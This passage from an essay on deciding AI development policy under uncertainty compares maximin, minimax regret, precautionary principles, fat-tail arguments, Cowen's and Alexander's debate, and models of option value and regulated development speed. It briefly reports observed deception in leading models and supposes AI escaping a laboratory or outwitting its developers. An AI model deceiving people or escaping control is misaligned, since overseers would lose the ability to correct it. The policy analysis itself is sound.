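Maximin and minimax regret do not use what officials know about the probabilities. Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1989 paper *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* analyses a rule that uses a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The chooser calculates each option's expected value under every distribution in the set and judges the option by the lowest result.

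If the chance of danger is between 0.1% and 25%, both options do worst at 25%. Full speed is then worth −175 and slowing down is worth 2.5, so the government should slow down. If new evidence lowered the top of the range to 3%, full speed would be worth 67 and slowing down would be worth 61.9, so the government should choose full speed. The rule is the same as expected value when the range contains only one probability, and the same as maximin when it runs from 0% to 100%.

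One argument for the rule is that it explains a common attitude to unknown odds, which Daniel Ellsberg made famous in 1961. One urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn whichever colour wins. No single probability for the second urn explains this, because anyone who thinks red is less likely than 50% should prefer the second urn when black wins. The rule values each bet at its lowest expected value, so if the prize is $100, a bet on the first urn is worth $50 and a bet on the second is worth nothing, because the second urn may contain no balls of the winning colour.

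Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain conditions chooses as if she followed this rule. Most of the conditions are standard, such as ranking options consistently. One nonstandard condition, uncertainty aversion, is that someone who finds two gambles equally good never thinks a mixture of them is worse. Bets on red and black from the unknown urn may seem equally poor, but tossing a coin to choose between them gives exactly a 50% chance of winning, whatever the urn contains. Another condition is that her preference between two gambles does not change when both are mixed with the same certain result in the same proportion.

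The theorem derives the set of probabilities from a person's preferences, not from evidence about AI, so it does not show which probabilities a government should take seriously. In this example, only the highest probability matters, so one forecaster who says 25% can determine the policy even if a hundred others say 0.1%, unless the government has a reason to exclude her.

*Objective and Subjective Rationality*, a later paper on the same kind of model, describes a stricter standard, under which a choice is objectively rational if its expected value is at least as high as the alternative's under every probability in the set. Slowing passes this test if the chance of danger is between 5% and 25%. If the range is 0.1% to 25%, neither option passes, and choosing between them by comparing their lowest expected values is rational only in the paper's subjective sense. A government that must justify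 its policies to its citizens has a much stronger case when a policy passes the stricter test.

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons to focus on bad outcomes. One is pessimism about unknown probabilities, and the other is giving bad outcomes extra weight even when the probabilities are known. If research established that the chance of danger was exactly 2%, the first reason would no longer apply and expected value would favour full speed, by 78 to 64.6, but someone who gives bad outcomes extra weight might still prefer to slow down.

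### Adding a hostile rival

The original table leaves out the possibility that slowing causes a catastrophe of its own. Suppose there is a third case, in which the AI is safe but a hostile rival takes over if the government slows down:

| | AI is benign | AI is dangerous | Rival takes over if the government slows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 100 | −1,000 | 100 |
| Slowing | 70 | −200 | −1,200 |

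The rules that favoured slowing now favour full speed:

| Rule | Without the rival | With the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities (expected value) | Slowing: −65 against −450 | Full speed: −267 against −443 |
| Maximin (worst outcome) | Slowing: −200 against −1,000 | Full speed: −1,000 against −1,200 |
| Minimax regret (largest regret) | Slowing: 30 against 800 | Full speed: 800 against 1,300 |

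Adding another catastrophe can reverse the answers again. If full speed might frighten a rival into starting a war, and that case has a value of −1,500 for full speed and 70 for slowing, all three rules favour slowing again. Maximin and minimax regret need no probabilities, but their answers depend on which catastrophes someone includes in the table. A case in the table has the same effect whether its chance is one in ten or one in a billion.

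Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule is less sensitive, because evidence can limit how likely each case is. If the chance of dangerous AI is at most 25%, full speed is still worth −175 in the worst case. Slowing remains better as long as the chance of a takeover cannot exceed about 14%. Under expected value, slowing is better only if the chance of dangerous AI is above a threshold, which rises by about 1.5 points for every percentage point of takeover risk. The threshold is 3.6% with no takeover risk and 11.3% with a 5% chance of takeover.

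What belongs in the table depends on which choice is being made. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's proposal for a treaty to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. On this framing, wrongly refusing to sign leads to human extinction, while a country that wrongly stops loses AI's benefits and may fall behind countries that don't sign or don't comply. Barrett and colleagues point out that this framing omits other catastrophes, such as malicious use of less capable AI, and any action that a country might take alone. Takeover by a rival is a much more obvious worry for a country that slows down alone than for one whose rivals have signed a treaty and can verify each other's compliance. Judging whether such a takeover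 is realistic requires evidence, which none of these decision rules provides.

### The precautionary principle

Many people express the case for slowing AI as "better safe than sorry", which is roughly the precautionary principle. Governments adopted a weak version in the Rio Declaration of 1992, agreeing not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as an excuse for postponing cost-effective action against serious or irreversible environmental damage. In 1998 about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists at the Wingspread conference agreed on a stronger version, which calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment and places the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead. Narayanan and Kapoor place that burden on the people who want to restrict AI.

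Under the weak version of the precautionary principle, a lack of proof that AI will escape human control is not enough reason for a government to forgo requiring safety tests. Sunstein thinks this is trivial because everyone already accepts that certainty is unnecessary. But governments have often used missing proof as a reason to wait, as they did with asbestos and lung disease. The philosopher Daniel Steel argues that the weak version also rules out methods that lead to inaction whenever probabilities are missing, including any cost-benefit analysis that requires them. But the weak version doesn't specify which precautions a government should take.

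Sunstein's main objection to the strong version of the precautionary principle is that every option carries some danger. He concludes in *Paralyzing Principle* that a consistently precautionary government could neither act nor do nothing. Developing AI at full speed might lead to a loss of control over it, while slowing down might delay cures or let a hostile rival take over.

Defenders of precaution reply, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that hardly anyone wants precautions against every possible harm. Most versions of the principle apply only to severe threats, and in many past cases regulating was much less dangerous than not regulating. This is a good answer for asbestos, which could be replaced with another building material, but it does not settle the case of AI if slowing development could also end in catastrophe.

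Two governments could both claim to be cautious while adopting opposite policies on the speed of AI development. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart, 2025) counts maximin, minimax regret and choosing by the worst expected value as forms of precaution, and the first two favour full speed once the decision table includes a rival.

### Does AI meet the conditions for maximin?

Gardiner proposes a narrower precautionary principle. It recommends maximin only if Rawls's three conditions hold and the threat is realistic.

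Loss of human control over AI comes fairly close to meeting the first condition, the absence of reliable probabilities, but cybercrime does not. Officials may be able to defend a probability range for loss of control, but a range as wide as 0.1% to 25% does not settle the choice in the table.

The condition that people care little about the gains they give up is harder to meet. Gardiner thought action on climate change met it because the world economy could manage the cost. Sunstein disagrees, arguing that following maximin on climate change would probably raise energy prices sharply and increase unemployment and poverty. He also thinks eliminating the worst cases of AI would sacrifice extraordinary gains in wealth, health and safety.

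A temporary slowdown gives up less than a ban. In Jones's model with risk aversion of 2, even a permanent loss of 10% growth reduces lifetime utility by only about 5%. But someone who dies during the delay from a disease that AI could have cured loses far more. The economist Jonathan Aldred instead takes the condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can make up for them. Extinction might be one. On that reading, slowing could be right even if the gains from AI are enormous, but anyone who accepts the reading would also have to reject any realistic chance of extinction that comes from slowing.

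If people cared nothing about the gains, maximin would be trivial, because nobody objects to avoiding a catastrophe when they give up nothing they value. Sunstein therefore suggests asking how much worse the worst case is and how much is lost by avoiding it. In the original table, slowing down is 800 units better than full speed in the worst case and 30 units worse otherwise. This is a good reason to slow down even when the probability is unknown, but it is not conclusive, because full speed has the higher expected value if the chance of danger is below 3.6%.

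The rejected option must have a possible outcome that is unacceptable, and human extinction clearly is. The cautious option must also guarantee a result that people can accept. Slowing does this in the original table if −200 is tolerable, but it guarantees no such result if it could let a hostile rival take over. Sunstein likewise warns against eliminating a worst case if doing so creates other uncertain risks.

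The last condition is that the threat must be realistic. The philosopher David Resnik thinks scientific arguments can make a threat plausible even if nobody can give its probability. These arguments might appeal to similar cases or to how well a hypothesis explains the facts. For superintelligence, Barrett and colleagues find that the evidence consists of analogies, past transitions and theoretical arguments. They count this as evidence, though weak and contested. The threat of a rival's takeover has to meet the same standard. If a government demands experiments to establish one danger but accepts a plausible story about the other, that difference in standards will determine its policy.

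Sunstein still thinks strong protective measures are reasonable when a risk is truly catastrophic, its probability is unknown, and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. Some of his reasons don't depend on unknown probabilities. Sunstein (2006) argues in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* that people sometimes underestimate the expected cost of catastrophic losses, and that politicians may delay precautions because the costs come immediately and the benefits much later. Both problems could affect AI policy even if everyone agreed on the risk.

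### When the expected loss has no limit

Expected value takes every outcome into account, but the worst ones can still dominate the result. Suppose a loss of 1 unit has a 10% chance, and each tenfold increase in the loss makes it a hundred times less likely. The losses add 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on to the expected loss, for a total of about 0.11. If each tenfold increase makes the loss only five times less likely, they add 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and so on, and the expected loss is infinite even though every possible loss is finite.

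A probability distribution has a fat tail if the probability of extreme outcomes falls slowly as they become more extreme. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argues that ignorance itself produces fat tails, because past observations reveal little about events far outside experience. Someone who uses limited data to estimate how much outcomes vary must allow for the possibility that they vary much more than they do in the data.

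Weitzman combines this with the assumption that extra consumption becomes more and more valuable as people approach having nothing. In his model, its value rises faster than the probability of such poverty falls. His "dismal theorem" is that, without a limit on how bad things can get, people should sacrifice an unlimited amount today for a little more consumption in the future. Cost-benefit analysis then gives no finite answer.

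His main example was climate change. He used a 5% chance of eventual warming above 10°C and a 1% chance of warming above 20°C, figures he called extremely crude. He included "runaway computer systems" in a short list of other possible nightmares, but his intuition was that climate change was more critical.

An analyst can get a finite answer by capping the loss, as Weitzman himself does, but the answer then depends on the cap. In the fat-tailed example, raising the cap from 1,000 units to a million raises the expected loss from 1.5 to 12.7. Extinction is an obvious cap for AI, but people who count only the present population will set it much lower than people who also count all future generations.

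Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replies that a fat tail produces the result only if the tail is very fat or people are extremely averse to risk, and only if there is no limit to their losses. He studied falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. With a tail roughly like the one he found, the theorem would hold only if risk aversion were at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe. He also estimated from ancient ice that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by at most about 12°C.

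Neither finding is very reassuring about AI. Past wars and oil crises reveal little about what would happen if people lost control of AI, and no physical measurement sets a similar limit on the damage. Nordhaus himself mentions "robotic enslavement" as one of the exotic events that justify attention to extreme risks.

His more relevant point is that the theorem does not compare policies. If no policy can prevent the worst outcomes, those outcomes should not affect the choice. Slowing AI might also have a fat tail, for instance if a hostile rival could do unlimited damage. If both options have infinite expected losses, the difference between them is undefined, so the theorem provides no reason to slow down. Weitzman similarly asks how to compare the extreme risks of climate change with those of remedies such as nuclear power.

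Extreme events can matter a great deal without making a decision impossible. Nordhaus gives the example of officials who ban building within 100 metres of an earthquake fault, based on the kind of earthquake that occurs once a century. Considering rarer earthquakes might increase the distance to 200 metres, but still rarer ones would change it very little, so the officials can choose a sensible limit. If the distance kept growing as they considered ever rarer earthquakes, there would be no best policy.

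### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

If losses have no limit, even an extremely small probability can justify enormous spending. Nordhaus imagines that deflecting an asteroid would cost $10 trillion. Under Weitzman's assumptions about utility, society should pay this even if the probability of a catastrophic impact had about a million zeros after the decimal point. Nordhaus thinks it is more realistic to treat near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad. Societies could then accept a tiny chance of disaster when preventing it would be ruinously expensive.

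Very large finite losses cause a similar problem. If dangerous AI at full speed were worth −1 billion in the original table instead of −1,000, slowing would have the higher expected value whenever the chance of danger was above 3 in 100 million. Nobody can tell whether the true chance is that high. If a rival's takeover were also worth −1 billion, the choice would depend almost entirely on which of two tiny probabilities was larger.

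A government could decide to ignore any probability below a cut-off, such as 1 in a million. Weitzman objects that such cut-offs are arbitrary. They can also lead a government to overlook a substantial risk. Suppose AI could cause a catastrophe in a thousand separate ways, each with a chance of 1 in 2 million. A government that ignored each one would overlook a total risk of about 1 in 2,000. It should therefore add up the probabilities of the different ways a catastrophe could happen before applying a cut-off.

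Most published estimates of the risk from AI are not tiny. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% is thousands of times higher than one in a million. It is too low to justify slowing in the original table, where the catastrophe counts as −1,000 and the threshold is 3.6%. If the catastrophe counted as −10,000, the threshold would fall to about 0.31% and slowing would be better. It is therefore possible to accept the superforecasters' estimate and favour slowing without relying on a minuscule probability or an infinite loss. Anyone who rejects all the estimates needs other evidence that the danger is realistic, because the size of a possible loss is as much a reason to race to stop a hostile rival as it is to slow down.

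## The argument that ignorance is a reason to carry on

Some people accept that nobody can calculate the harms of AI and conclude that development should continue. They point out that earlier inventors could not calculate the effects of their inventions either, and that most people today are glad those inventors went ahead.

### Cowen's argument

The economist Tyler Cowen made the best-known version of this case in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution. He argues that nobody had any real idea what printing would change when it began, and that people knew just as little at the start of the fossil fuel era. The press made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible, but it also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao, and Cowen suggests it had a part in Europe's wars of religion. He still thinks anyone who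 could replay history would choose to have the press.

In outline, his argument runs:

1. Nobody can foresee the long-term effects of a radical new technology.
2. Every specific forecast about AI is therefore unlikely to come true, including the forecast that it will kill everyone.
3. Holding AI back would not preserve the present, because the long period of American dominance without radical technological change is ending anyway.
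4. Going ahead offers immense benefits, while a society that holds back may go through the same upheaval and get nothing for it.
5. Societies should therefore "take the plunge".

Cowen uses his third premise to answer the objection that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land. He replies that staying on the ground is not an option. He also supports work on alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend, and has funded some of it.

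Cowen thinks long discussions of AI risk make people too pessimistic, because it is easier to describe how everything might be destroyed than how a complicated future would hold together. This may explain some of the pessimism, but if destroying things is easier than creating them, disasters may be more likely as well as easier to imagine.

### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander replied on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to argue that because nobody has any idea what will happen, everything will be fine. Alexander looks for a better version of the argument and tests each candidate on an imaginary case in which astronomers see a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth.

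One argument is that people have made perhaps a hundred major inventions since agriculture and none has killed everyone, so the risk from a new one is close to zero. Alexander answers that a human-like species has given rise to a more intelligent one about a dozen times, and each time the new species wiped out its predecessor, so the risk is close to 100%. He does not rely on either figure. Choosing between them requires an argument about what AI is like, and Cowen's post doesn't contain one.

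Another candidate is to count possibilities. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or long dead, and if "they kill everyone" is one entry in a list of 100, its chance seems to be 1%. But anyone can shrink that figure by lengthening the list, for example by dividing missionaries into several kinds. The rule of treating unknown outcomes as equally likely has the same fault. Cowen's second premise has a similar weakness. Each detailed story about AI may be improbable, but the small probabilities add up, so the broad outcome the stories share may not be.

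The last candidate is to treat anything unproven as false. Alexander recalls doctors who said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus spread between people, when nobody had yet studied the question.

Alexander's own proposal is less convincing. He says that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. But a person who knows nothing about the colour of a ball would then give 50% each to red, blue and green, which adds up to 150%. Alexander reached his own estimate of 33% for extinction by AI by thinking about the question, and he asks Cowen to produce a number and defend it.

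Alexander also leaves part of Cowen's case unanswered. Cowen does not claim that everything will be fine, since he expects a great deal of harmful disruption from AI. Alexander also does not address whether restraint is just as uncertain. A more serious problem for Cowen is consistency. He predicts that the good will considerably outweigh the bad, that the stable period will end soon, and that AI could help with other existential risks. If no one can foresee the results of radical technologies, these forecasts are doubtful too. Cowen could reply that he is relying on a broad historical pattern instead of a detailed scenario, but then his argument depends on how much the pattern shows.

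### What past inventions show

Anyone who looks back over a hundred inventions will find that none of them wiped out humanity, because otherwise nobody would be alive to look. If each invention had carried a 1% risk of extinction, humanity would have had about a 37% chance of surviving all hundred. With a 5% risk each, the chance would have been about 0.6%, but any survivors would see the same record.

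Philosophers disagree about how much this weakens the evidence. Even if we ignore the problem, the record offers little reassurance, because a hundred inventions with a 3% risk each would all turn out safe about one time in twenty. A 3% risk is more than ten times what Growiec and Prettner's imaginary planner would accept under their main assumptions.

But survivors can still see smaller disasters. If inventions had often come close to killing everyone, people would remember several that killed a tenth of humanity. They don't, which is evidence that printing and steam power were never that dangerous, but weaker evidence about a technology that works differently.

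The record also leaves out the benefits people gave up. A post at Econlib (2007) argues that when people prevent change, the progress they never see is as much a loss as the losses they do see. For example, nobody can list the patients who died because a cautious government discouraged someone from looking for a cure.

Whether people could recover from a mistake matters more. Fires destroyed cities, but the people who rebuilt them could use brick and organise fire brigades. Suppose a new technology is equally likely to do 10 units of good a year or 10 units of harm a year, for ten years. If society can never stop using it, the expected value of trying it is zero. If people can recognise the harm after a year and stop, they risk losing 10 units for an equal chance of gaining 100, so the expected value is 45. If a harmful technology would instead destroy the society, a loss of 1,000 units,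 the expected value is −450. People know equally little about the technology in all three cases. Cowen's examples are mostly like the second case, in which people can stop or adapt, and he gives no reason to think that AI is too.

### Freedom to innovate as the default

Two older positions also favour letting inventors proceed, and both depend on people being able to correct mistakes.

The philosopher Max More wrote *The Proactionary Principle* (2005) as an alternative to the precautionary principle. He wanted decision-makers to count the harm from restrictions and lost opportunities as fully as the direct effects of a technology, and to give high priority to people's freedom to innovate. More (2006) argues that the precautionary principle is biased against human creations and lacks proportion.

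More's principle is not really an argument from ignorance, because it calls for measures "proportionate to the probability and magnitude of impacts", and people don't know either of these if the harms of AI are incalculable. Econlib reports that he also ranks more certain threats above less certain ones, and irreversible threats above temporary ones. Human extinction by AI is highly uncertain but irreversible, so the first criterion lowers its priority and the second raises it.

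Adam Thierer, a policy analyst in Washington, defends what he calls permissionless innovation. He argues that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that a government should stop them in advance only if somebody makes a compelling case that serious harm will follow. He thinks society can deal with other problems as they appear. He also sees a role for professional bodies, which his study for the R Street Institute (2023) credits with developing ethical norms and drawing attention to the risks of algorithms. This approach has worked well for websites and mobile apps, whose faults usually show up quickly and can be fixed, but it gives much less protection if the first serious failure is permanent.

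### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject p(doom) estimates as a basis for policy, reach a more moderate position in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and expect it to transform society over decades, because organisations are slow to change how they work. Since experts will probably go on disagreeing about the dangers, they want governments to concentrate on resilience, which is the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They sort the policies into four groups:

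- Protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets.
- Building knowledge and expertise, by funding research on AI risks, requiring developers of high-stakes systems to disclose more, and hiring technical staff in government.
- Preparing for particular dangers, with early warning systems, compulsory reports of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers.
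- Spreading AI more widely, by promoting competition and the open release of models.

They think the first three groups would help whatever happens. Spreading AI widely would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control, so they recommend doing it cautiously and being ready to change course.

None of this is a case for speeding up AI development. Narayanan and Kapoor want useful AI to reach more people, but they also support regulation and argue that it is compatible with adoption. They mainly oppose nonproliferation, or limiting who can have powerful AI through licences, export controls or bans on models that anyone can download. They argue that the knowledge needed to build such AI is already widespread, and that if most software depends on a few models, one flaw exposes all of it.

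Narayanan and Kapoor moved somewhat closer to supporters of restriction in 2026 without giving up their main claim. The journalist Derek Thompson had argued in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) that AI is abnormal because even its developers do not know what abilities will emerge. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in May with *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They accept that limiting access to advanced systems might help in the short run, but think it would gain only a few months because freely available models follow so closely behind. In November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a research organisation that will, among other things, measure progress towards AI that automates AI research. It said that slowing change "can buy valuable time", but objected to preserving the status quo for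 its own sake. Narayanan and Kapoor still hold that human institutions limit the speed of change, and that resilience is the most neglected defence.

Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with earlier technologies works better for some risks than for others. Slow adoption protects jobs, but they acknowledge that criminals do not have to wait for an organisation to reform itself. For cyberattacks, they rely on a different precedent. Freely available programs have for years found software flaws on a scale no human could match, and defenders have used them to make systems safer. Even so, 15-year-olds brought down major shopping sites in the early years of the internet, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to put schools, hospitals and power grids in real danger.

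On loss of control, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI system would have to prove reliable in minor tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones. This assumes that a system's behaviour in minor tasks reliably predicts its behaviour when it has more power. Researchers have already observed some deception in leading models, which Narayanan and Kapoor treat as an engineering problem. A critical essay, *AI is not normal technology*, grants that they are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but objects that AI might still change human life more than any earlier technology. Even a correct forecast of the most likely outcome can be a poor basis for policy if the unlikely outcomes are much worse.

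Resilience can prevent some disasters as well as soften them. For example, laboratories that screen orders for synthetic DNA make a biological attack harder, whether or not the attacker uses AI. But even a resilient society cannot recover from extinction. Resilience also requires governments to pass laws, spend money and coordinate many agencies, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the American government has so far done little of this.

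### Restrictions can be hard to reverse too

Defenders of carrying on reply that restraint can also do permanent damage. Bostrom bases his case against long delays on the deaths of people waiting for a cure, which can't be reversed. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that controls on AI would become a lasting expansion of government power over what people may build, publish and research. Global regulation worries More because it could impose the most restrictive policy on everyone. No freer country would then be left to show what that policy was preventing.

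Some of these losses are more permanent than others. If a cure arrives ten years late, many people die, but later generations still benefit from it, whereas extinction would leave no later generations. How much this difference matters depends partly on whether future people count. A tyranny that used AI to make itself impossible to remove would be closer in permanence to extinction than to a delayed cure. But carrying on could also produce such a tyranny, if a single company or government gets far enough ahead.

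The history of restrictions is mixed. In the 1990s the American government limited exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Narayanan and Kapoor use the episode as a warning, but courts and officials later lifted most of these restrictions, which shows that governments can undo them. By contrast, Narayanan and Kapoor link dynamite terrorism to a growth in surveillance that the public accepted. Whether limits on AI would last probably depends on how a government writes them, especially whether they expire unless legislators renew them.

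### Who has to make the case

Cowen (2023), in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, puts the burden of proof on the people who are worried. He thinks they need a more convincing case and are too willing to empower the state against a risk that is far from certain. A commenter at Astral Codex Ten calls this kind of demand "null hypothesis football", because one person assumes there is no risk until somebody proves otherwise, while another could just as well assume danger until somebody proves safety.

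More recently Cowen has challenged people who worry about AI to make predictions that investors could use. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, answers that the most worried people have usually given him optimistic financial advice, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. They expect AI to become extremely powerful, with some chance that it then kills everyone, and the first expectation matters more to an investor. So their failure to bet against the market is little evidence that they are wrong or insincere.

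Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that a government should need stronger reasons to act before anyone has demonstrated harm, to restrict people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or to bypass the normal democratic process. Under this standard, requiring companies to report accidents needs little justification, while banning downloadable models needs a lot. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, similarly favour cheap preparations now for a slowdown that may never be necessary, since slowing down could delay new cures.

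This is more useful than a single burden of proof, but it doesn't account for how bad the first demonstrated harm might be. Waiting for a demonstration is reasonable with online fraud, where the first victims lose money and everyone else learns from it, but the first demonstration of an irreversible loss of control could itself be the catastrophe.

Two people can therefore agree that nobody can foresee the effects of AI and still want opposite policies. One expects mistakes to appear early, while people can still correct them, and wants proof of danger before the government restricts anyone. The other thinks people might be unable to correct even the first big mistake, and so wants proof of safety. Ignorance alone doesn't support either policy. Each person also needs evidence about whether people could learn from mistakes in time to reverse them, and a political argument about who should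 bear the risk until that evidence exists.

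## Slowing down in order to learn

Slowing AI development could give people time to find out how dangerous it is before they make a mistake they cannot correct. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied similar decisions about the environment, such as whether to build on a natural area that nobody could restore afterwards. A government that leaves the area alone can still build there later, and keeping that choice open is valuable in itself if the government might learn more in the meantime. Economists call this option value.

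### When waiting pays

Suppose a government must decide whether to let a new AI system spread through the economy. There are two periods, and the government cares equally about both. In each period of use, the system brings 10 units of benefit if it is safe and does 30 units of harm if it is not. The chance that it is harmful is 20%, so a period of use is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 units on average. The expected totals are:

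| Policy | Use is permanent | The government can withdraw the system |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt now | 4 | 10 |
| Wait one period and find out whether it is harmful | 8 | 8 |
| Wait one period and learn nothing | 2 | 2 |

If use is permanent, adopting now gives 2 units in each period. A government that waits gets nothing in the first period. But if it learns the truth, it will adopt the system only if it is safe, which is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 units. If it learns nothing, it has lost a period of benefits.

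Information is also worthless if it cannot change the decision. In this example, the government should adopt the system whenever the chance of harm is below 25%. If a study would move the government's estimate from 20% to either 16% or 24%, the government should adopt the system either way, so it has no reason to wait for the results.

The right-hand column assumes that one period of use reveals any harm. Adopting now is then worth 2 units in the first period and 8 in the second, which is better than waiting. The case for delay is therefore strongest when a mistake would be permanent and people can learn about the danger without taking the risk.

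### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

Economists distinguish learning by waiting, in which time and research reveal a technology's dangers, from learning by doing, in which people discover them by using it. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, examines what a government should do if harms come to light only through use, and finds that it should sometimes adopt a technology even though it expects to lose at first. In one example, with a 30% chance of harm, the first period of use would be worth −2 units on average. But it would show whether the system was safe, and because the government could withdraw a harmful system, the second period would be worth 7 units on average, for a total of 5. With that option to withdraw, adoption in the example is worthwhile up to a 40% chance of harm.

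If the government cannot withdraw the technology, its best choice may be to adopt it partially. Gans assumes that wider use makes a hidden harm easier to notice, so if a third of the economy uses a harmful system, the government has a one-in-three chance of finding out. If the chance of harm is 20%, the government should start at two-thirds of full adoption. This is worth about 4.7 units, compared with 4 for full adoption. Waiting would be worth 8 units if research alone revealed the truth.

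In 2023 an open letter asked AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. According to *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of Gans's work, the reason for such a pause is to learn during it. The letter proposed that companies and independent experts use the time to write shared safety rules.

Gans mainly considers harms that society would survive, such as misinformation and job losses. In a separate working paper, Gans finds that holding companies liable for harm afterwards often works better than restricting them beforehand. Neither learning by doing nor liability helps much if the first clear sign of danger is the catastrophe itself.

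Waiting may also limit what safety researchers can learn, because they may need advanced models to study. Bostrom prefers a late pause for this reason. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) says the 2023 letter looks premature in hindsight, partly because building larger models has since taught people much about their benefits and dangers. But this is an argument about when to pause. Researchers can keep studying the best existing models during a pause, and a model advanced enough to teach them about loss of control may also be advanced enough to cause it.

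The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, prepared for governments by experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls a closely related problem the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, but evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Governments that act early may commit themselves to rules that don't work, while governments that wait for strong evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. One way to choose between these mistakes is to consider option value, by asking which mistake could later be undone. A useless testing requirement wastes money until legislators repeal it, whereas a loss of control over AI could be irreversible.

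### Adopting a technology gradually

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) studies how quickly a technology should spread when people learn about it just by waiting. In the model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be harmful, and some of the sectors using it could not then switch back.

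Each year without a disaster is evidence that the technology is safe. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it is harmful, and that a harmful technology causes a disaster at an average rate of 10% a year. After ten years without a disaster, the chance that it is harmful has fallen to 27%, and after twenty years to 12%. The best policy is to start with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and add others as people become more confident that the technology is safe. Adoption is usually slow at first and speeds up only once people are fairly sure that it is safe.

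Acemoglu and Lensman also find that a faster-improving technology should often spread more slowly. Suppose that in some sector the old technology produces 1 unit a year and improves by 1% a year, while the new one produces 1.5 units. After a disaster, the new technology does damage worth twice its output. The planner discounts the future at 5% a year.

- If the new technology improves by 2% a year, a sector that cannot switch back loses 75 units in today's terms. Using it brings an immediate gain of 0.5 units a year, so the sector should use it only if the yearly chance of being stuck with a harmful technology is below 0.67%.
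- If it improves by 4% a year, the loss is 175 units, because the damage grows along with the technology's abilities. The sector should then use it only if the chance is below 0.29%.

Faster improvement also increases the benefits, but a short delay postpones only a small part of them. The result applies when the damage after a disaster would exceed the technology's benefits, and it can reverse in the early years, when faster improvement quickly makes the new technology more attractive.

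Companies in the model adopt the technology too quickly if they pay for only part of the damage. Taxes set separately for each sector could correct this. If such taxes are impractical, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough.

Their model fits AI in schools or newspapers better than it fits loss of control. It is about using technology that already exists, but a dangerous AI might escape from a laboratory before any sector adopted it. Years without serious harm are also weaker evidence of safety if the danger appears only in more capable systems, because we would learn little from ten safe years with weak models about one that could outwit its developers.

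### A speed limit for a company that knows more than the government

Governments often know less about a technology than the company developing it. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the best policy when the government does not even know how the company learns.

In their model, the technology is either good or bad, and the company cannot scale it back after scaling it up. The company also cares less about harm than society does, or more about gains. Suppose the next increase in scale brings 100 units of benefit if the technology is good and 200 units of harm if it is bad, but the company counts only half of the harm. Society benefits on average only if the chance that the technology is bad is below a third, but the company will go ahead if it is below a half. At 40%, the company goes ahead and society loses 20 units on average.

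*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) describes "weak optimism", in which the absence of a disaster can repeatedly leave a company just hopeful enough to continue when a government with the same information would stop. The paper shows that a simple tax on development can fail badly in such cases, because the company may remain hopeful enough to keep paying it. A hard limit prevents this.

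The 2026 paper applies the idea to the speed of development. The government works out how fast it would scale the technology if it controlled the company and had only its own information. It sets that pace as the limit, adjusts the limit as it learns more, and charges the company nothing for staying within it. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy gives society a better worst-case result.

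If the company goes as fast as it is allowed to, society gets the pace the government would have chosen. If the company goes more slowly, it has either learned something discouraging or wants to keep its options open. Since it worries less about harm than society does, any reason that is enough to slow it down is also enough for society to want the slower pace. The government cannot guarantee anything better, because the company might know nothing that the government doesn't.

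Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that, when the technology has a finite number of possible levels, this is the only policy that both provides the same guarantee and never gives the government a reason to replace it halfway through. That matters because a company may ignore a limit that it expects the government to abandon.

The guarantee assumes that the government and the company start with the same probability that the technology is good. The speed limit depends on that probability, and people disagree widely about it for AI. With the numbers above, a government making a single decision would allow the increase if it started with a 10% chance that the technology is bad, but forbid it if it started with 40%. The policy therefore protects a government that does not know how a company learns, but the government still needs some idea of how likely the danger is.

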